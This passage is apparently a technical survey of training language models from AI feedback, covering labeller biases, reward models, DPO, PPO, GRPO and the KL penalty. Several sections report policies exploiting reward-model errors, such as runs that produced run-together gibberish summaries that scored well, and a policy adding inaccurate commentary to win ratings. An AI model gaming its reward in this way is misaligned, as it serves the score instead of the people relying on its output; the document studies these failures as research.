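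The direction of a judge's conflicts can reveal a position bias even when the conflict rate is below 50%. A judge that is only unsure should choose the first position in both orderings about as often as it chooses the second in both. The large PaLM 2 had conflicts on only 18% of pairs, but 94% of those conflicts favoured the first position, so noise can't explain the imbalance.

Averaging over both orders stops position from favouring either response, but it can't restore the information lost to position bias. If an experimenter keeps only hard verdicts and treats verdicts that conflict between orders as ties, a judge like Gemma 2 gives a usable preference on about a fifth of the pairs.

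### Length

Swapping the order of the responses has no effect on length bias, because the longer response is longer in either position. People have the same bias or a similar one. Lee and colleagues' trained policy wrote summaries averaging 164 characters, compared with 132 for the SFT model. To adjust for length, they fitted a logistic regression that uses the ratio of the two summaries' lengths to predict which one a human rater prefers, then used it to estimate win rates at equal length. The adjustment lowered the policy's win rate over the SFT model from 71% to 59%, and lowered the win rate of the policy trained on the extra-small model's labels from 68% to 59%.

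At least half of each policy's advantage was therefore associated with length. Some of this may be legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, and the regression can't separate length from whatever tends to accompany it. But if human raters favour length for its own sake, a labeller that agrees with them perfectly will share that bias, and it won't show up in any agreement score.

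*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, used as a labeller, tended to score detailed, stylistically appealing answers higher even on problems where correctness should have decided the score. People preferred the trained policy's answers to the SFT model's in 58% of comparisons, but the share they found satisfactory fell from 62.9% for the SFT model to 58.3% for the trained policy. The drop amounts to only 11 answers on 240 test prompts, so it could be partly chance. In one example, the models were asked for the line that follows a well-known line of Chinese poetry. The SFT model gave only that line, while the trained policy added much more of the poem and an inaccurate commentary.

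A toy experiment can avoid most length bias by making every response the same number of tokens, although labellers may still favour other signs of effort, such as lists or confident phrasing.

### Self-preference

A model may rank its own answers highly because it is biased or because the answers are good. An experimenter can separate the two by comparing its rankings with other judges' rankings of the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this for medical questions and finds that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

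Awuni and colleagues tested whether the bias extends to other models in the same family, such as a large Qwen judging a small one. They compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with outside judges' support for the same answers. The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 percentage points more support than outside judges did. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is less reliable, because it mixes bias with answer quality. The Qwen models had written the best answers and the Yi models the worst, so that comparison showed 16 points of favouritism by the Qwen judge and none by the Yi judge.

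The predictability of the text may explain much of the judges' preference for responses from their own model family. On average, a judge gave each token of a same-family response about twice the probability it gave a token from another family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers do not claim that predictability causes the preference, since something else could make the same text both predictable and highly rated.

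Other studies disagree about how common the bias is. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in every model it tested on tasks involving images, and favouritism in nine of twelve pairings among Qwen-based models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family effect in three model families after adjusting for human scores and outside judges. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern among its frontier judges. A family effect of a few points seems plausible for small open models but can't be assumed.

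### When the labeller and the policy share a family

Small projects often use a larger model from the policy's own family as the labeller, since both run on the same software. This is less dangerous than the figures above suggest, because the policy usually writes both responses in a pair, so a fixed bonus for same-family text cancels out. Position and length bias affect the labels whatever the labeller's family. Length bias is the biggest concern because swapping the order of the responses doesn't remove it.

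A labeller's preference for predictable text doesn't cancel out when it compares two responses, because one is usually more predictable than the other. If the labeller and the policy assign high probability to similar text, the labels will favour whatever the policy already tends to write. The experimenter can check for this bias by recording the log-probability that the labeller gives each response and testing whether it predicts the label.

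A labeller's bias towards responses from its own model family matters when the responses come from different models. Li, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rank nine responses to each prompt, including some written by ChatGPT and GPT-4. A reward model trained on a dataset like that could partly be learning to recognise responses from models in the labeller's family.

A related problem, preference leakage, arises when the model that evaluates a policy, or a closely related model, also wrote some of the policy's training data. For example, if one model writes the SFT examples and then compares the finished policy with a baseline that never saw them, the policy may win because its outputs resemble the judge's own writing. A judge from an unrelated model family is safer for the final evaluation, even if a related model supplied the training labels.

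Unlike the labeller, the reward model benefits from sharing an origin with the policy. Malik and colleagues found that policies improved much less when the reward model and the policy had different starting points, even when both came from the same Llama 3.1 base model. It is therefore sensible to choose the labeller for its accuracy and build the reward model from the policy's own SFT checkpoint.

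### An audit before training

An experimenter can find a labeller's worst problems in a day or two, before training on its labels. The test pairs should come from the policy after SFT, because a labeller that judges fluent chatbot replies well may do badly on a tiny model's broken sentences.

The first step is to label about 300 pairs by hand, without seeing the labeller's choices. If the labeller agrees with 75% of the hand labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 80%. That is precise enough to reject a labeller that chooses at random, but not to choose between two prompts that differ by two percentage points. A second person should label the same pairs. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs, excluded one whose answers barely agreed with the others', and found that the remaining two gave the same answer on only 266. If two people can't agree on which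 story is more cheerful, it is probably better to revise the written principle before changing the labeller.

Measuring agreement separately for each type of prompt is useful because accuracy can vary widely between them. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5's labels were 58.6% accurate overall, but 78% accurate on open questions and 48% on multiple-choice ones.

Checking for position bias needs no human labels, so the experimenter can check every pair. The conflict rate and the split between the two positions are worth recording. A conflict rate above 50%, or a heavily one-sided split, is a reason to try another model or to score the responses separately.

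To check for length bias, the experimenter can regress the labels on length. As Liu and colleagues explain, fitting a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features, and length can be one of those features. With A and B assigned at random, the model is

log-odds that the labeller picks A = b · ln(length of A / length of B) + c · h,

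where h is 1 if the human rater chose A and −1 if they chose B. The coefficient b measures how much the labeller favours length beyond what the human choice explains. If b is 1 and the human term is set aside, a response twice as long as its rival gets a bonus of ln 2, or 0.69, and wins two times in three.

With 300 pairs whose lengths typically differ by about a third, the standard error of b is about 0.4, so even a strong bias could be hard to detect. The experimenter can reduce the standard error by dropping the human term and fitting the model to all the labels. With 5,000 pairs, it falls to about 0.1. Running the same regression on the human choices then gives some idea of whether people share the preference.

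A more direct test than regression is to vary length while holding quality fixed. The experimenter pads each of a few hundred responses with a sentence that adds no information, then asks the labeller to compare the padded and original versions. If the labeller usually picks the padded one, length or apparent effort is influencing the labels.

### Tasks with a right answer

Agreement with human raters is a sensible standard for helpfulness or tone, where the experimenter wants to capture people's preferences. It works less well when only one response is correct. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should first consider whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. When a user asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better response than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. They also argue that human raters in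 a hurry often reward the longer or more plausible answer on hard problems, so a judge that agrees with these raters repeats their mistakes.

*JudgeBench* avoids relying on human preference by using questions with known solutions. It samples several answers to each question from GPT-4o and pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, producing 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style gives little indication of which is correct.

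GPT-4o judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly and solved 54.6% of the problems, which suggests that judging isn't always much easier than writing an answer. It was better at judging than solving in maths (75.0% against 58.9%) but worse in coding (59.5% against 73.8%). The benchmark puts judges at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it uses only questions on which GPT-4o's own answers were inconsistent and requires the same verdict when the two answers are swapped. Still, these results give little reason to expect a labeller to mark work reliably on problems it can't solve.

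As in *S2J*, an answer key makes the labels much more accurate. When Li, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check final answers against the known solutions before comparing the reasoning, label accuracy rose from 48% to 82% on multiple-choice questions and from 56% to 80% on maths. The main reason to use a labeller instead of a rule on such tasks is to study the labeller's mistakes. With the key, the experimenter can identify every wrong label and then look for the same errors in the trained policy.

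For a preference with no right answer, such as one for cheerfulness, an interpretability experiment can work with labels that don't match human taste. If a labeller consistently rewards exclamation marks, the policy will learn to use them, and the experimenter can look for the circuit that produces them. But the experimenter will misinterpret that circuit if they believe the labels record cheerfulness. Hand-labelled pairs are useful here mainly because reading the ones where the labeller disagrees with the hand label is a quick way to find out what the labeller is rewarding.

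## How labels become a reward or a loss

A preference label compares two existing responses. To train a policy on such labels, an experimenter can turn them into a reward, which scores any new response, or into a loss on the labelled pairs. The choice affects how closely the policy follows the labeller and what the experimenter can examine afterwards.

### A reward model trained on soft labels

The usual pipeline puts a reward model between the labeller and the policy. For each pair, the reward model scores both responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference d = r(A) − r(B) into a predicted probability q = σ(d) that A is better. If the labeller's soft label is p, the cross-entropy loss is

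−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q).

The derivative of this loss with respect to d is q − p, so training increases d when q is below p and decreases it when q is above p. For the soft label of 0.625 from the earlier example, the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by 0.51. A hard label sets p to 1, but q stays below 1 for any finite d, so training keeps increasing d until other pairs counteract it or the experimenter stops training.

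Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on a labeller's preferences as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. Their reward models started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same size as the policy, and most of their labels came from PaLM 2 Large. Training took two to three passes through the data. Reinforcement learning then needs only the small reward model, so a slow or expensive labeller can still be practical.

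In *HRLAIF*, Li and colleagues report practical details that also apply to small projects. They used nine responses to each prompt, which made 36 pairs. The reward model overfitted easily when they shuffled all the pairs together, so they kept the pairs from each prompt in the same batch. This also saved computation, because the model could score each response once instead of processing 72 responses for 36 separate comparisons. They limited rewards to between −10 and 10 while training the reward model, to prevent extreme scores later.

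### Why a reward model goes stale

A reward model usually learns from responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, its responses become less like those examples and the reward model's scores become less reliable, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the SFT model's summaries ends with a question. A dataset of 10,000 pairs contains about 20 such summaries. If these were good for other reasons, the reward model might learn to add 1.0 to the score of any summary that ends with a question. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of such an ending by e^10, or about 22,000, and ends about 96% of its summaries with a question. The reward model is now mostly scoring a kind of summary that appeared only about 20 times in its training data, and the labeller might rate most of these summaries poorly.

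Lee and colleagues noticed something similar in their policy's output, where several summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" although the original posts didn't ask that. They don't explain why, and staleness is only one possible cause.

An experimenter can detect staleness by pausing every few hundred steps, labelling a few hundred new pairs from the current policy, and checking how often the reward model agrees with the labeller. If agreement has dropped, the experimenter can add the new pairs to the dataset and retrain the reward model. Lee and colleagues considered repeated retraining too time-consuming, but it should be quick with a toy policy and a reward model of the same size.

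### Using the labeller's score directly

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model, a method they call direct RLAIF. A language model judge scores each response as the policy writes it. The reward is the probability-weighted score from 1 to 10 described earlier, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The judge doesn't go stale in the sense above, because it wasn't trained on the early policy's responses, but it can still be wrong about unusual text.

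The judge has to score every response the policy samples. With Lee and colleagues' settings, eight passes through about 117,000 training posts would need over 900,000 scores, while labelling their 92,000 summary pairs in both orders would take about 184,000 calls. Lee and colleagues used the extra-small PaLM 2 as the judge to limit the computation.

Direct scoring also changes the size of the reward. In the earlier example, responses A and B had average scores of 7.1 and 6.7. Linear rescaling turns these into 0.36 and 0.27, a difference of 0.09. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the pre-training ratio of A's probability to B's by about six. The same score distributions gave a soft label of 0.65. A reward model would learn a difference of 0.62 from that label, and the same β would then multiply the ratio by about 240,000. An experimenter comparing the two methods should therefore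 match the policies' KL divergence from the reference model instead of using the same β.

The two methods may also reward different things. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that separate ratings of two responses disagreed with a direct ranking of the same pair in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI raters. Some of that disagreement could come from tied ratings, which can't match a ranking with a winner. Still, collecting both kinds of label for a few hundred pairs before choosing a method would be sensible.

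### The policy that maximises the objective

The first section stated which policy maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. The proof is short, and DPO follows from it. For one prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses y:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Since r(y) equals β · log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β))].

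The expression π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because it generally doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z, gives a distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Writing the objective in terms of π* gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

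A case with two possible responses shows the trade-off. Suppose the reference model produces A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and the labeller prefers A with probability 0.75. The reward difference is then ln 3, or 1.10, so let A's reward be 1.10 and B's be 0. With β at 0.5, e^(r/β) is 9 for A and 1 for B. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 1.8 and 0.8, and dividing by their sum of 2.6 gives the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B.

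| Policy | Probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Optimal policy | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 0.29 |

The policy that always produces A has the highest expected reward, but the penalty cancels most of the gain.

With a real language model, nobody can calculate Z by adding up every response, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different responses of 20 tokens. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the optimum by sampling responses and adjusting the policy, and most of the practical difficulties arise in that process.

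### From the optimum to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid both the sampling and the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β · log Z, so that term cancels. The probability of preferring A to B becomes σ(d), where

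d = β · log(π*(A) / π_ref(A)) − β · log(π*(B) / π_ref(B)).

DPO puts the policy being trained in place of π* and fits it to the preference labels. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, the loss for a hard label is

−log σ(β · log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β · log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))).

For soft labels, the experimenter can use the reward model's cross-entropy loss with this new d. In the two-response case, the policy starts identical to the reference model, so d is 0 and the predicted preference is 0.5. When the probability of A reaches 0.69, the two terms of d are 0.62 and −0.48. Their difference is 1.10, which gives a predicted preference of 0.75. This matches the label, so training stops at the policy in the middle row of the table.

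If the only label is a hard one, that A is better, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves towards always producing A, whatever the value of β. In a real dataset, conflicting labels and a limited number of training steps usually stop the policy from going that far. But a language model with consistent judgements produces few conflicting labels, so soft labels are particularly useful with DPO.

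When A and B are the only possible responses, lowering B's probability has to raise A's, but when there are many, both can fall. Suppose A and B each start with a probability of 0.01, and training lowers A's to 0.005 and B's to 0.0001. The loss improves because A is now 50 times as likely as B, yet the policy produces A half as often as before. The lost probability has gone to unlabelled responses. Anyone using DPO should therefore track both responses' probabilities as well as the loss.

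Lambert points out that DPO still learns a reward model, defined by the policy and the reference model together. He also notes that DPO, unlike reinforcement learning, doesn't generate new responses during training. The data therefore can't show what the policy has started to write, and β doesn't directly control those responses.

DPO is still an attractive starting point for a small project. Rafailov and colleagues report that it was much simpler to implement than RLHF and matched or exceeded it at controlling the sentiment of generated text, a task close to making stories more cheerful.

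### Labelling new samples during training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, combined DPO-style losses with continuous labelling. At each step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair. The training data therefore always comes from the current policy, and the method needs no reward model, which could become outdated as the policy changes. In human evaluations on several tasks, Guo and colleagues found that this method outperformed both RLHF and the same kinds of loss on fixed datasets. They could also change what the policy learned by changing the labeller's instructions.

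Working in rounds is a compromise that uses fewer resources. *Self-Judge* (2024) describes a method by Yuan and colleagues in which a language model scores responses, then the experimenter pairs them by score and trains the policy on the pairs with DPO before the next round begins.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) replaces the hard labels with scores that the labeller gives during training. The policy trains on its own responses by next-token prediction, with larger weights on the better ones. The formula for π* shows why weighting can work. In the two-response case, 100 samples from the reference model would contain about 20 copies of A and 80 of B. The weights e^(r/β) are 9 for A and 1 for B, so the weighted counts are 180 for A and 80 for B. Next-token prediction on these weighted samples gives A a probability of 180/260, or 0.69, the same as under the optimal policy.

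It is unclear how much new samples help in general. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, used DPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Llama, each once on pairs containing its own responses and once on pairs containing the other model's. Mistral's win rate against a fixed baseline was 71.1% with its own responses and 68.5% with Llama's. Llama did slightly better with Mistral's responses (47.6%) than with its own (45.0%). Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither difference is convincing. The test was also weak, because their usual method took one response in every pair from GPT-3.5, and none of the pairs came from a policy partway through DPO.

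### How well AI labels worked

The best-known comparison of AI and human labels is still Lee and colleagues' work, which first appeared in 2023 and was published in 2024. All their policies started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Three human evaluators ranked each set of responses without knowing which policy produced each one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first-named policy won, before and after the length correction described in the previous section.

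| Comparison | Task | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | Summaries | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF against SFT | Summaries | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | Summaries | 50% | 47% |
| RLAIF against SFT | Helpfulness | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | Helpfulness | 64% | 61% |
| Same-size labeller against SFT | Summaries | 68% | 59% |
| Direct RLAIF against SFT | Summaries | 74% | 65% |
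| Direct RLAIF against same-size labeller | Summaries | 60% | 56% |
| Direct RLAIF against SFT | Helpfulness | 66% | not reported |

Evaluators judged the harmlessness of each response separately. They rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. The RLAIF policy did better than the RLHF policy even though its reward model matched held-out human labels slightly less often (69.7% against 72.1%).

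AI labels worked about as well as human labels for summaries and helpfulness, and better for harmlessness. The significance tests account for variation among the ratings, but not for how much the policies would vary if the team retrained them with different seeds. The human-label policies also relied on some AI feedback. To choose the final version of each policy, the team picked four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model compare their responses with the SFT model's, and read about a dozen examples.

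Direct RLAIF's 60% win rate over the policy with a same-size labeller is harder to interpret because the labelling format also changed. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring avoids both staleness and the information lost in distillation. But the extra-small model compared summaries for the same-size policy and scored them individually for direct RLAIF, which also avoided its severe position bias. An experimenter could separate these explanations by training a reward model on pairs labelled with the individual scores and comparing the result with using the scores directly.

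*Efficiently Aligning Language Models With Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), a more recent paper, treats direct scoring as a baseline to improve on. Ye and Benton trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments, with another copy of Haiku as the judge. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, acted as the expert and gave written feedback on a small number of responses. The baseline was training on Haiku's own scores. The upper limit was training on Opus's scores, which they considered impractical in general. Even a judge that can't go stale needs checking against something better, because the policy can over-optimise its scores. Their method trains against the Haiku judge in rounds and stops each time this starts to happen.

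### Is the gain just a stronger teacher?

Sharma and colleagues argue that experiments can overstate the value of AI feedback. In many open-source projects, GPT-3.5 wrote the responses for SFT and the stronger GPT-4 labelled the preferences. The policy might improve only because the SFT data was poor, in which case the experimenter could have used GPT-4's responses for SFT instead.

One study compared AI feedback with SFT, using about 46,000 prompts and several open models. One version of each model was trained by SFT on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, then by DPO on GPT-4's labels for the rest. Another was trained only by SFT, on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts. For most models, AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's responses, but SFT on GPT-4's responses matched or beat AI feedback for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the SFT responses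 and the labels, AI feedback added little or nothing. GPT-4 was also the evaluator, with the same prompt it had used for labelling, which should have favoured the models trained on its labels.

A simulation of 100 possible responses, ranked by true reward, illustrates a possible reason. A weak student mostly produces responses around the 40th percentile, and a strong teacher mostly produces responses around the 80th. Even with 500,000 labelled pairs of the student's responses, preference training leaves the student well below the teacher, because the pairs rarely include a very good response. Training the student to imitate the teacher works better. Lowering β would push the student further, but it would also amplify errors in the learned reward.

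Lee and colleagues' same-size result partly answers the objection. Their policy beat its SFT starting point with a labeller no larger than itself, so a larger labeller is not necessary. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that the most capable models don't necessarily give much better feedback.

Poor SFT data could still explain the same-size result. The SFT model was trained on the summaries that accompanied the Reddit posts, and evaluators preferred the main RLAIF policy's summaries to those in 79% of comparisons. The extra-small labeller could probably recognise better summaries than the SFT model had learned to write, and it might have written better ones too. Lee and colleagues don't report a control with SFT on the labeller's own summaries, which would settle this.

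Their helpfulness result is stronger evidence against the objection. The judge and the starting policy were the same model, so imitating the judge's ordinary responses would not have improved the policy. Direct RLAIF still won 66% of comparisons against the starting policy. The improvement must have come from using the model to select among responses, although some of it could reflect a preference for length or style that human evaluators share with the judge.

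The objection therefore seems right when the labeller can write much better responses than the policy, which will nearly always be true for a one- or two-layer policy. SFT on the labeller's text would probably produce a better toy model than preference training. It is also a useful control for studying what preference training does to a network, because a feature that appears after both kinds of training can't be specific to learning from preferences.

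### What each method leaves to study

The methods also differ in the evidence they leave for interpretability work.

| Method | When the labeller runs | What remains besides the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Before training | The reward model and a log of scored responses |
| Direct RLAIF | On every response | A log of scored responses |
| DPO on fixed pairs | Before training | The labelled pairs |
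| DPO on new pairs | At every step | Labelled pairs in the order the policy wrote them |

A separate reward model is the most useful of these, because it can be as small as the policy and the experimenter can inspect its internals to see what it rewards. In direct RLAIF, the same information is inside a judge that may have billions of parameters, and such a large model is much harder to analyse even if its weights are public.

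A log of scored responses can show when a behaviour began and whether it earned a higher reward. If exclamation marks become common at step 200, the experimenter can compare the scores of earlier responses with and without them. The log takes little storage for a toy policy, but the experimenter has to set it up before training. DPO on fixed pairs produces no such log, because the policy generates no responses during training. Saving copies of the policy regularly and sampling from them recovers some of this information.

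DPO still provides an implicit reward, β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which anyone with the policy and the reference model can calculate for any response. Because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, this reward is also a sum of per-token contributions. If most of a cheerful story's implicit reward comes from its final exclamation mark, the policy has probably learned something narrower than cheerfulness.

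The same calculation works for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the result matches the reward model's scores, up to a constant for each prompt, only if the policy has reached the optimum. Comparing the result with the scores shows which parts of the reward the policy has learned and which it has missed.

For a first experiment, a reward model trained on soft labels is probably the best choice, with DPO as a second condition. Both can use the same labelled pairs, so training the second policy needs almost no extra labelling. Because the labels are identical, if a circuit appears only in the policy trained with the reward model, the experimenter can look for its cause in the reward model or the reinforcement learning.

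## Why reinforcement learning on language models is hard to get working

Reinforcement learning has to move the policy towards the optimal one using a limited number of sampled responses, each with a single score. Small experiments often fail at this stage, even when the labels are good.

### The policy gradient

Expected reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all possible responses. The reward doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so only π(y) changes as training adjusts them. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over the policy's own responses:

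∇J = E[r(y) · ∇log π(y)].

The experimenter estimates the policy gradient by sampling responses and scoring them, then changes the weights to make each response more probable in proportion to its reward. REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm that does this. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe its estimate of the gradient as unbiased but high in variance, which means that it is right on average but can be far off for any one sample.

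Some of this noise arises because a response has many tokens but only one score. The response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the formula multiplies every token's gradient by the same reward. Suppose a labeller gives a 50-token story a high score because of the word "laughed". The update makes all 50 tokens more probable, including the 49 that did not affect the score. Those tokens also appear in low-scoring stories, so the irrelevant changes cancel out, but only after many samples.

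The size of the rewards adds more noise. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, each has a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 11 and 10. If a single logit controls the choice, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Sampling A gives an estimate of 5.5 and sampling B gives −5. Their average, 0.25, is the true gradient, but each estimate is at least 20 times that size, and the estimate from B has the wrong sign.

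Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from both rewards gives an estimate of 0.25 whichever response the policy samples. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) includes the proof that a baseline doesn't bias the gradient. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of ∇log π(y) is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero. The baseline can depend on the prompt and the text so far, but not on the token whose probability is being adjusted. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and the main algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate it.

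### PPO

PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from each partial response. If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after the word "laughed", that token gets most of the credit. This addresses both sources of noise, but the value network is usually as large as the policy and its predictions are poor at first.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They started the value network as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to score summaries. With this setup, PPO needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value network, although a toy experiment can easily fit all four in memory.

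Generating text is slow, so PPO uses each batch of responses several times (four in Huang and colleagues' runs). After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ of the token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling, and maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where A is the token's advantage and ε is usually 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, this objective stops encouraging it once its probability passes 0.12. With a negative advantage, it stops discouraging the token below 0.08. Clipping prevents one lucky batch from changing the policy too much, but it also discards any information the batch might still hold. It isn't a strict limit, because updates for other tokens can still move the probability further.

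### GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, usually about eight, and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one of eight responses succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is 0.354. The successful response therefore has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.5.

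| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure has a large effect on the policy. If all eight rewards in a group are the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. This happens in about 92% of groups when the success rate is 1%, but in fewer than 1% of groups when it is 50%.

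Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise when a language model supplies the reward. If seven responses score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the last one has an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. Yet the difference of 0.01 may be only noise in the labeller's judgement. Liu, Chen and colleagues also object to the division because it gives more weight, without good justification, to prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which seems the better choice for an experiment with a labeller.

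GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the effect of irrelevant tokens averages out only through repeated sampling. It still works about as well as PPO in many settings. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports average scores across six maths benchmarks of 50.0% for GRPO and 50.9% for a version of PPO, with three runs of each. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value network now dominate, although some researchers argue that value networks help with long tasks. Leaving out the value network saves memory, which matters little for a toy policy, but it also removes a component that can fail.

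### When there is no good response to reinforce

The policy must produce a response before training can reinforce it. *WinDOM* (2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model to locate items on a computer screen. The model needed supervised training first, because when GRPO started from the base model, formatting errors dominated the early rewards and accuracy never exceeded 30%.

In the logs, the average reward stays near its minimum and most groups have no spread in reward. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs on one or a few GPUs, recommends checking the spread within groups and the code that extracts answers. A policy can appear unable to solve the task because the code can't find its answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest sampling eight responses to each prompt before training and counting how often at least one is correct.

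The prompt format can also hide a model's existing ability. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five maths benchmarks when Liu, Chen and colleagues gave it the bare question, but 7.9% when they put the question in a template written for another model. Given suitable training questions, reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to around 40% with either format. A researcher who saw only the templated runs might credit reinforcement learning with a gain of more than 30 points, although most of that gain only recovered accuracy lost to the template.

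A labeller's graded scores reduce the problem, because one poor story can still score slightly higher than another. But if every story is nearly incoherent, the differences between scores may be mostly noise. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) used PPO to train five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on children's stories, news articles and encyclopaedia text. They trained their reward models on artificial pairs, in which the worse text was truncated, shuffled or taken from another example.

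One hypothesis is that PPO helps only when the SFT model has a perplexity below 20. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a value of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Every reward gain above 0.2 came from a model below that limit. But three of the eight models below it didn't improve, all three of them trained on news articles, and only three of the fifteen models made statistically significant gains. Low perplexity therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. The usual remedies are more SFT, easier prompts, or a reward that gives partial credit.

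### Setting the KL coefficient

If β is too low, the policy can move far enough from the reference model to exploit errors in the reward model. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with four random seeds and a β of 0.05. Two of the runs reached KL divergences of around 50 and 85. Their summaries included strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", and GPT-3.5 preferred these runs' summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

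Both runs scored higher on the training objective, even with the KL penalty included. At a KL of 85, the penalty was only 4.25, less than the reward model's mistakes could add to the score. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the policy gave each token it chose, on geometric average, about five times the probability the reference model did. The usual sign of this failure is a KL that keeps rising along with the reward. An experimenter can raise the penalty's coefficient, β, or save checkpoints and use one from before the text deteriorated.

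If β is too high, the KL stays near zero, the reward barely changes, and the responses still resemble those of the SFT model. A low learning rate or frozen weights can produce the same pattern. To tell these causes apart, the experimenter can set β to zero for a short run. If the reward still doesn't change, the penalty isn't the cause. Some training code adjusts β automatically, raising it when the measured KL is above a target and lowering it when the KL is below. Haque and colleagues set their target at 6.

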